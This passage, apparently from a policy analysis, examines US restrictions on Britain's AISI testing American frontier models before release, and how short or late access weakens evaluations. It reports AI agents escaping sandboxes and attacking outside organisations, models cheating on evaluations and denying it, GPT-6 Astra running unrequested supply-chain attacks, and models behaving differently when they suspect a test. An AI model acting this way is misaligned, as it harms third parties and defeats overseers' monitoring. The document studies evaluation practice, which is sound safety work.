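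None of the officials quoted in the reports of the request or its withdrawal cited this incident. The senior American official spoke about American companies and American systems, not about AISI's security. ITPro mentioned the incident in its article on Mythos 5.1 but did not present it as Anthropic's reason for withholding the model. The incident may have influenced people in private, since it involved Anthropic's model and became public a few weeks before the company withheld the next one. But the restriction excluded every foreign organisation, so AISI's exclusion does not need a separate explanation.

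The incident is a fair reason to question how AISI tests dangerous models. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and acknowledged that work remained. But the incident does little to justify preferring American testers, because American companies had similar failures. Anthropic had admitted shortly beforehand that agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

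AISI also examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack, in an analysis of 23 October. Anthropic conducted its own analysis, and both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models had become more aware of being evaluated.

This disagreement matters for safety because a model that behaves well only during tests could be just as dangerous in use. The disagreement is also easier to investigate when more than one organisation has the model. Anthropic reported that outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and that this made the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

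### The British reply

The British government did not publicly criticise the request. It said in a statement that AISI was still working closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that "no country can tackle" the risks alone. Britain had reason to be polite, since it needs American goodwill to see American models. The sharper language about protectionism came from officials whom the Financial Times did not name.

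One British argument rests on AISI's record. The institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, including with the American government, and de Zoete presented its relationships with developers as a reason to go on trusting it. In August Eastern Eye reported that recent tests had found AI systems creating fake identities and hiding their actions without being told to, and that the findings were helping developers strengthen safety measures. AISI wanted to keep its established practice of testing models before release. It was not asking to test them before the United States did, so American officials would not answer its case by replying that a good record does not entitle it to be first.

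The argument from shared risk is stronger. Many British hospitals, banks and government networks run the same software as American ones. NDTV Profit reported that Narayan said in October that frontier AI had already found over 1,000 possible weaknesses in two government trials. If the British government gets a new model late, it starts looking for such flaws late. When British testers find a flaw in software that both countries use, fixing it protects Americans as well.

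This reply is weaker if the British government finds flaws and discloses them carelessly, because that could alert attackers before American operators had installed repairs. Washington could address this by agreeing with AISI on when to publish, without withholding the model. The British and American institutes already had some experience of this from their joint tests in 2024.

A delay can also keep findings from the public. The officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reports also had it take down its announcement of agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI would probably stop sharing findings with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control.

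One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, who heads ONCD, so the office that reportedly asked companies to keep models from AISI had also helped to quieten CAISI. CAISI did publish the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but AISI may be the only government tester that publishes much about new American models. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, AISI published a report on Astra's behaviour in simulations, so the request did not stop it from releasing findings on a model it had already tested.

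AISI's experience with Mythos 5 gave it a particular reason to want Mythos 5.1. Anthropic later reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. AISI could have studied some of this behaviour in Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model, but only after release and with stricter safeguards.

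On balance, the United States has a strong case for early access and a weaker one for *exclusive* access. Exclusive access helps mainly if a British tester would leak the model or disclose its findings too soon. AISI's incident makes that worry more reasonable than it was before August. But a government worried about AISI's security could ask for better safeguards there, and nobody has reported that Washington did.

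### What the reversal restored

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could now give Britain early access without "running afoul" of the administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

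Narayan said in London the next day that Britain had worked closely with the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. LBC's headline reported that the White House had reinstated access, but The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1. "Retain" is accurate if the request threatened AISI's future access more than it had reduced its access so far.

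The Telegraph attributed the reversal to Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. Both may have contributed, but these are British explanations and the reports contain no American one, so it is impossible to tell whether officials in Washington were persuaded by the arguments for joint work, wanted to please an ally or had finished the review they cared about.

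Narayan promised that AISI would have access to models before release, but the public statements do not establish that it will receive them at the same time as the US government. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. If American officials test it until 20 March and AISI receives it on 21 March, Narayan's promise is kept even though the United States tested the model first.

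Bloomberg's account comes closest to describing equal timing for both governments. NDTV Profit, which carried it, described the reversal as the end of a policy that required White House approval first. If companies no longer need approval, they can give a model to both governments on the same day, but they do not have to. The reports also did not explain how the reversal fits with the framework under Executive Order 14409, which may still put the US government first.

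The reversal appears to have made access before release possible again, though perhaps after American review. Neither government has published an agreement on the order of testing. Officials made the request informally and seem to have withdrawn it the same way, so they could make it again without changing any law or published policy.

When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. LBC had reported before the speech that he would call for Britain to develop more of its own technology to gain a greater say in how AI develops.

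### AISI's tests since the reversal

Narayan named only one model in the reported parts of his speech, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which he said AISI was then evaluating. This was evidence that AISI had access to a leading American model, but weak evidence about the reversal, because the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, and AISI might have received Argon anyway.

AISI was again testing Anthropic's most capable models within about a month of the reversal. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and its next Mythos model, Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reported that AISI, the research organisation METR and a third evaluator, Frontier Design, had tested the underlying model before release. Anthropic's system card includes a section on AISI's testing, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as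 its developers intend.

Anthropic had also loosened its restrictions on customers. It now offers Mythos 5.2 to "vetted organizations" through its verification programmes, without the explicit limit to American organisations that it placed on Mythos 5.1 in September. Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.1 through the same programmes. The published accounts do not make clear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

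They also do not settle who tested Mythos 5.2 first. Help Net Security does not list the US government among the testers, but a classified review by the NSA might not appear in a public account. AISI could have tested the model before, after or alongside American officials.

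## What late or short access does to test results

Suppose a developer finishes a model W days before releasing it, and one government has a first-access period of E days. A second tester then has W − E days before release, or none if E is at least as long as W. If they tested in parallel, both would have all W days.

Under the American framework, E can be up to 30 days. Suppose American officials use all 30. If the developer leaves 30 days before release, the second tester starts on release day. If the developer leaves 45, the second tester gets 15 days, or ten or eleven working days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). To allow that much time, the developer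 would have to leave about 58 days, with 30 for the Americans and 28 for the second tester.

Testers got far less than four weeks even before the framework existed. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that AISI was among those with less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ending American priority would therefore not guarantee AISI enough time. But if developers kept to similar schedules, a 30-day wait would leave AISI no time to test before release.

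Competition makes a longer W unlikely. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about eight weeks after the wider launch of GPT-5.6, so a 58-day wait would have been about as long as the gap between the two models. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed 19 days later. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Opus 5.5 three weeks after that. A tester who received Astra on release day and spent 20 working days on it would have finished on 30 September, after OpenAI had already released two more GPT-6 models.

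### What testers can try in a week

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. Testers can use existing prompts and public tests, but usually have no time to design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that went wrong. This judgement is based on published evaluation reports and other research, not on an experiment that gave the same testers different amounts of time. A well-prepared team could do better.

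Preparation has limits, though, because a new model can be too good for the tests that are ready. In AISI's self-contained cyber tasks, a model must break into a test system and find a hidden string of text. Only six of these tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all six on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A tester who discovers this on the first day has to find harder tasks. If access lasts only a week, the tester may have to report that the model is at least as capable as the tests can measure.

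Mistakes in testing can also take time to find. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration in its earlier tests, according to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had unrestricted access to its own model. An outside tester with a week of access might have noticed such an error only after its access ended, or not at all.

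A developer that can't offer more days of testing could partly compensate by giving testers deeper access. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, which can give a more precise estimate from fewer samples. They also suggest sharing more information about the model, so testers can interpret their results faster. But testers need time to use this material, so it would help less in a very short test.

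### How a limit on computing power understates capability

Testers usually limit how much computing power a model can use on each attempt, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model working on a long task may use millions of tokens as it tries commands, reads the results and corrects its mistakes. If it reaches the limit before finishing, the tester records a failure, even if the model would have succeeded with more tokens.

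Until late 2025, token limits did not affect results much, because models tended to get stuck long before they ran out of tokens. AISI and Irregular, another organisation that tests models' cyber skills, then tried larger limits on some of their private tasks. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

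*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), then tested whether this also happened outside cyber security. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, it received feedback on whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when its working memory filled up, the software replaced the earlier part of the record with a summary.

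The table compares scores at the usual published limits with scores at the study's higher limits, averaged across the models and both kinds of feedback.

| Tasks | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 mathematics problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
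| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and 12 mathematics problems are a small sample. The gains in software engineering were tiny partly because the limits were already generous. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million, it found a gain of about 25% on the two software collections. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference, even though the usual limit was low. A tester who is short of time can therefore use a low limit for some subjects without losing much.

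McFadyen and colleagues analysed data from 71 of AISI's find-the-flag cyber security tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens and five attempts per task. All ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit, so their scores were lower bounds on what they could do.

This seems to be because longer tasks need more tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for judging danger. One such task is the 32-step network attack that AISI calls The Last Ones, which no model completed with a limit below 30 million tokens.

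The token limit can change a test's main result. AISI often reports an 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, AISI estimated a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. It also found that cyber capabilities had grown about 60% faster over the past year when measured with the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A government that relied on quick tests with low token limits would underestimate both the latest model and the rate of progress.

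The larger figure also needs caution. AISI chose the 2.5 million limit so that it could compare models over several years, and warned that its estimates for long tasks depended on very few examples. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of the submitted answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most collections. This matters a lot in medicine, where a user may not know which answer to trust, but less in hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

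#### Whether money or time is the obstacle

A government can afford high token limits. In the March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. The expense is a greater burden for smaller organisations. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 runs for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public comparison of AI agents, recently cost about $40,000, and argues that cost now determines who can evaluate models.

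How fast the developer lets AISI use the model is probably a tighter constraint. Those 355 attempts could use up to 17.75 billion tokens, which is about 1.2 billion a day over 15 days, or more than 3.5 billion a day over five. The tester can run many attempts at once if the developer provides enough capacity. AISI's studies varied the number of tokens, not the number of days, so they are evidence against short access only where a short deadline forces the tester to use fewer tokens. With ample capacity, a week could be enough for the computing, but it would leave little time for people to check the results.

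### Cheating and the need to read transcripts

Low token limits make models look weaker than they are, but hurried checking can make them look stronger. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had attempted to cheat in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules. A model might search the internet for a published solution, or attack the software that runs the test instead of the simulated company it was given as a target. If the tester misses this, the model gets credit for a skill it has not shown.

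CyberScoop reports that the study covered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview from Anthropic. All five sometimes cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, which led AISI to think that a developer's training methods had a large influence on cheating.

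In one case, a mistake in the set-up made a task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to succeed and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing system. This set off a security alarm, but AISI reported no damage.

AISI had another AI model read the records of many attempts and flag actions that looked like cheating. It adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that staff had found by hand. The monitor could still miss cases, so the reported rates are minimums. CAISI has built a similar tool and used it to search its old test records for cheating, according to NIST.

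When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating often did not appear in their chains of thought either. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of the chain-of-thought analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

AISI's staff review transcripts by hand to look for cheating in every capability evaluation that the institute publishes. They believe that no undetected cheating has inflated those results, although this is hard to prove. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's review slows publication, and the institute warned that pressure to move quickly could prevent testers from doing the checks that a reliable result needs.

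A hurried tester could therefore make two errors in opposite directions, and they would not reliably cancel out, because the token limit mostly affects long, hard tasks while cheating can affect any task with a loophole. The tester can't tell which error is larger without reading the transcripts.

### Tests of safeguards

Testers look for a way past a model's safeguards, so the result depends on how long they look. OpenAI accounts for this in its own tests of Astra. In one, an automated attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. OpenAI reports results for different numbers of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists every one, so a model could do well against ten attempts and badly against a thousand.

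AISI was still making progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 when Anthropic released the model in June. The absence of a completed jailbreak was therefore a much weaker assurance than it would have been if AISI's progress had stalled.

A tester also needs time after finding a weakness to check the developer's fix. Suppose the second tester has 15 days, finds a jailbreak on day 10 and reports it at once. If the developer takes four days to train a new filter, the tester has one day left to test it. The new filter might block the reported prompts but miss slight variations of them, or it might block too much legitimate work.

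### What ten runs can show

A model can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, so testers repeat each test. For long tasks, they often make only a few attempts. AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The model completed the whole attack in three runs and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic later supplied a newer version, which completed the attack in six of ten runs.

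The difference between six and three could be due to luck because the numbers are so small. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. These intervals use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is suitable for small samples.

| Model | Completed runs | 95% confidence interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
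| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap between 26% and 65%. Both versions could have a true success rate of 45%, for example, with the first slightly unlucky and the second slightly lucky. If their nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, a split between the versions at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. By the same method, even a gap at least as large as the one between Kimi K3's one success and the newer Mythos Preview's six would occur nearly 6% of the time.

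If each version were run 50 times and succeeded at the same rates, with 15 and 30 successes, the intervals would be about 18% to 45% and 45% to 74%. Chance would then be a poor explanation for the difference. But that would take five times as many runs, each of which could use up to 100 million tokens and produce another long transcript to check.

AISI had more evidence than these ten runs when it called the newer version stronger. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, represents an attack on industrial equipment. The first version never completed it, while the newer one did so in three of ten runs. Step counts also give more information than counts of completed attacks, because they distinguish a run that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 3. AISI's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but a tester with time for only one simulation could not have drawn it with much confidence.

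#### Rare behaviour

Small samples are even less reliable for detecting behaviour that is rare but dangerous. Suppose a model attacks a system outside its test in 5% of runs. In ten independent runs, the tester has only about a 40% chance of seeing the behaviour even once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 50 runs the chance rises to 92%, and it takes 59 runs to pass 95%.

A clean result from ten runs is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even if the true rate of unsafe behavior were 25%, a tester would have a more than 5% chance of seeing none in ten runs. After 50 clean runs, a tester could rule out rates above roughly 6% with about 95% confidence.

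These calculations assume that the tester recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If the tester reviews the results in a hurry and misses half the cases, the effective rate is 2.5%. The chance of finding the behaviour at least once then falls to 22% in ten runs and 72% in 50. Cutting review time can therefore waste many of the runs a tester has already completed.

The cyber exercise that led to AISI's incident in August had 122 runs, but AISI divided them among seven models. An even split would have given each model about 17 runs, and a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs has only a 58% chance of appearing at least once in 17.

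Testers can save some runs with optstop, a tool AISI has published that ends part of a test once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs on public benchmarks without affecting the scores. Those benchmarks included mathematics and writing tasks, and the savings might be smaller for long simulated attacks. The tool also requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single rare success may be what the tester is looking for. It could free time for the hardest tests, but testers with time for only ten runs could still miss something that takes 50 to find.

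### Whether the tested version is the released one

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, copies of the model saved at different stages of its development. They had the same name but different results, so readers need to know which one AISI tested for a given result. After testing the second, AISI warned that a later version of the same model could significantly change its estimate of what the best models can do.

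Developers face a similar problem when they compare their own models. OpenAI says that its launch scores are for the versions it tested at the time, and that its later comparisons may use newer versions of the same models. If GPT-5.6 Sol has a different score in the Astra system card than in its own system card, that doesn't necessarily mean either score is wrong.

If a tester starts 20 working days before release, the model may change so much that the results no longer describe the released version, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. When testers work in sequence, the second is more likely to see the final version, but may learn very little about it in only a few days.

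Testers can compromise by studying an early version thoroughly and repeating the most important tests on the final one. This works well for large changes. For smaller ones, sample size is again a problem, because ten runs on each version can't reliably detect a rise from 30% to 60%. The developer could help by explaining what it had changed, since extra training on cyber tasks would call for more new runs than a change to the model's tone. Continued access to the old version would also help, because testers or others could then repeat the original tests.

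A developer can also make a model more capable or more dangerous without changing its weights, by giving it new tools or more freedom to act. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Tests of Astra as a chatbot or coding assistant would not cover everything that could go wrong with an agent that runs continuously. Testers need to know about such plans in advance, or to test again when the new product appears.

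### When testing after release is good enough

For some purposes, it matters little whether a model is tested before or after release. AISI's research on token limits used models that were mostly months old, and its findings about test methods were just as useful. Researchers can also track long-term trends without seeing each model early, and a late test is often better for checking the finished product.

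Late testing is also tolerable when a model is unlikely to add much danger. If other models with similar skills have been available for months, defenders already know roughly what to expect. This was largely true of Kimi K3, which was well behind the best American models on cyber tasks. A restricted release can also leave time for testing before the model is widely available, if the tester is among those given access. The developer of a closed model can still repair a filter or withdraw the model if a late test reveals something serious.

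After a model is released, its safeguards can obstruct outside testers. Limits on how fast customers can use a public model may also prevent testers from completing enough runs, according to Charnock and colleagues. These obstacles are smaller for AISI, which says developers let it switch off their cyber filters as a trusted tester. If developers also give it enough capacity, AISI can run much the same capability tests after release as before.

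Even a good test can come too late to be useful. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a model has a new ability like this and its safeguards fail, attackers can start using it the day it is released. If a tester then needs four weeks to measure the ability, defenders get the results four weeks late. Testing that ends after the release can also reveal a weakness that would have led the developer to postpone it.

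Problems found late are hardest to correct in open-weight models, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded. Some developers of open-weight protein-design models try to make them safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI reported in October that this method worked, but that further training by someone who had downloaded the model could undo it. A developer who learns this before publishing the weights can add other protections or keep the weights private.

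## What a second government tester adds

If AISI can test a model only after its release, only one government can look for dangers while the developer can still postpone the launch. How much this matters depends on how often one tester misses a danger and how often a second tester would miss the same one.

### When two testers miss the same danger

Suppose the first tester has a chance m₁ of missing a particular danger, and the second has a chance m₂. If their errors are independent, so that one tester's miss doesn't change the odds of the other's, the chance that both miss it is m₁ × m₂. If each tester has a 30% chance of missing the danger, the chance that both miss it is 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

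Two government testers are unlikely to be fully independent. They may use the same public tests and the same software, and the developer may give both the same briefing about what the model can do. If the briefing omits an ability, neither tester may think to look for it. Statisticians measure this overlap as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if two equally good testers always miss the same dangers. The chance that both miss is then:

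m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

For a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%.

| Testers, each with a 30% chance of a miss | Chance that nobody finds the danger | Share of the first tester's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 30% | None |
| Two, independent | 9% | 70% |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| Two, correlation of 1 | 30% | None |

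A second tester that makes many of the same errors as the first is only half as useful as an independent one, but it still catches about a third of what the first missed.

Sharing methods in joint testing can make both testers better, but it also makes their errors more alike. In this example, two testers with a correlation of 0.5 would each have to cut their miss rate from 30% to about 16% to match two independent testers at 30%. Testers can learn from each other and keep some of their independence if each runs its own tests first and they compare notes afterwards, which is roughly how AISI and CAISI worked in 2024.

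The 30% is invented. Nobody knows a real tester's miss rate, because a danger that everyone overlooks doesn't appear in anyone's records. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If each tester wrongly reports a danger 10% of the time, two independent testers will raise at least one false alarm 19% of the time. To sort real findings from false ones, the second tester has to repeat the first one's test, which leaves less time to test for dangers the first one didn't check.

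### AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

AISI's report of 28 September 2026 describes a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside its assigned task. AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in which, according to OpenAI, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of all Astra's actions, so it could not reach a real system.

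GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in these tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

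AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. In its chain of thought, the model frequently considered whether it was in a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the setup. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a simulation. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before acting outside their instructions. The tests also ran without the cyber classifiers that normally block such activity.

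The result depended heavily on the wording of the task. In an early round of tests, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra showed it in only 2 of 500. A second tester who wrote the stricter instructions and ran the test 20 times would probably not have seen the behaviour at all. The published accounts do not explain why the later figure was 29.2% instead of 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the early result, and may have changed the scenarios or the way it counted.

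#### Why other testers reached the opposite ranking

OpenAI had concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In one of its tests, both models attempted the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a public collection of hacking tasks. OpenAI had planted an easier target, called a honeypot, in the software surrounding the test. A well-behaved model should leave the honeypot alone, even if it keeps failing at the assigned problem. Sol made a substantial attack on it in more than half the runs, and Astra never did.

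Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, also found Astra better behaved. It gave the models a simulated research task and checked whether they falsified the data labels.

| Tester | Behaviour | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Completed a supply-chain attack outside the task | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI | Attacked the honeypot | 0% | 55.4% |
| Apollo Research | Falsified data labels | 0.17% (17 of 10,000 runs) | 36% (36 of 100 runs) |

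All three results could be right, because the tests gave the models different incentives to overstep their tasks. OpenAI warned that its result of zero did not prove that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's and Apollo's figures would have expected Astra to stay within its task more reliably than Sol, but AISI found an important exception.

The testers had also learned from different accidents. OpenAI developed its honeypot test after its agents attacked Hugging Face. AISI based its scenarios on cases where models had attacked real open-source projects, and it had seen such behaviour in its own laboratory. In the incident it disclosed in August, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Testers with different histories tend to look for different things, so they are less likely to make the same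 mistakes.

This case compares a government tester with a developer and a private evaluator, so it is good evidence for using outside testers with their own methods but only indirect evidence for adding a second government tester. Direct evidence would require an American government result on the same behaviour, and none appears to be public. In August OpenAI had promised to work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra, so CAISI or the NSA may have run a similar test. Outsiders can't tell whether AISI replicated an American finding or caught something the American agencies had missed.

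AISI's report came 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. The system card OpenAI published on release day included the early result but not the comparison with older models, so the public had some warning. OpenAI also launched Astra with a new system that monitors for unauthorised actions, but it attributed the system to its own experience of using the model internally, not to AISI's findings.

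#### Three answers about hardened targets

Testers also disagreed about whether Astra could break into well-defended systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the abilities the firm observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But Astra broke into a widely used browser in a test where OpenAI's own experts supervised it for safety and gave it no ideas. It took 29 hours to break into a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release.

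On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts.

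Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out AISI's many caveats. The models ran without their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and some Windows protections were off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thought more computing power or a human guide could improve the models' results.

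The three testers evidently meant different things by "hardened", so their findings don't directly contradict each other. Still, a defender who relied on Irregular's conclusion alone would probably have underestimated GPT-6 Astra. Part of the difference may come from how long each tester let the model run. Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would usually have recorded a failure.

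The Zero Energy results came three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra had been public for about two weeks, according to a Guardian report cited in УНІАН's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

### Kinds of independence

Two testers that use different methods can still both stay silent about a danger if they face the same pressures. A tester that takes no money or instructions from the developer may still answer to a government with its own reasons to keep a finding quiet. It may also soften its criticism because it needs the developer to hand over the next model voluntarily.

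#### CAISI

CAISI has shown that it can find what a developer overlooked. In July 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. CAISI had early access to learn how the product worked, but attacked the released version.

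CAISI's independence from the White House is more doubtful. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two unnamed former officials who said in November 2026 that the White House had recently been given informal oversight of CAISI's staff. In April the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started, and some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in the months since, the head of NIST has been acting director.

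The Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking why in August. The first claim is slightly too sweeping, because CAISI published an assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July and guidance on AI incidents in October. But neither was a report on a new American model, and reports of that kind matter most to a country waiting its turn.

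CAISI's official duties can also conflict. It is supposed to evaluate American models for security risks and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. A frank report on an American model could give a foreign regulator a reason to restrict that model. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

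The White House did not respond to the Associated Press' specific questions about CAISI. Its defenders argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Secrecy can also be justified, since a detailed account of a model's hacking skills might help attackers, and federal agencies can act on findings they never publish. CAISI was still testing models internally in June. OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's power, which suggests that the company found the centre's work useful or preferred a civilian tester to an intelligence agency.

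Unpublished findings can protect the American government, but they don't help anyone else. In the simple model, American officials may have a 30% chance of missing a danger, but a British hospital that never hears the result is effectively certain to miss it. If the first tester doesn't publish, a second tester that does is the public's only government check, however good the first one is.

#### AISI

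AISI is not independent of its government either. It is part of a department that also wants AI to deliver growth and better public services. Developers see its findings first, and it publishes only some of its research, so the public depends on AISI's judgement about what to publish as well as on its tests.

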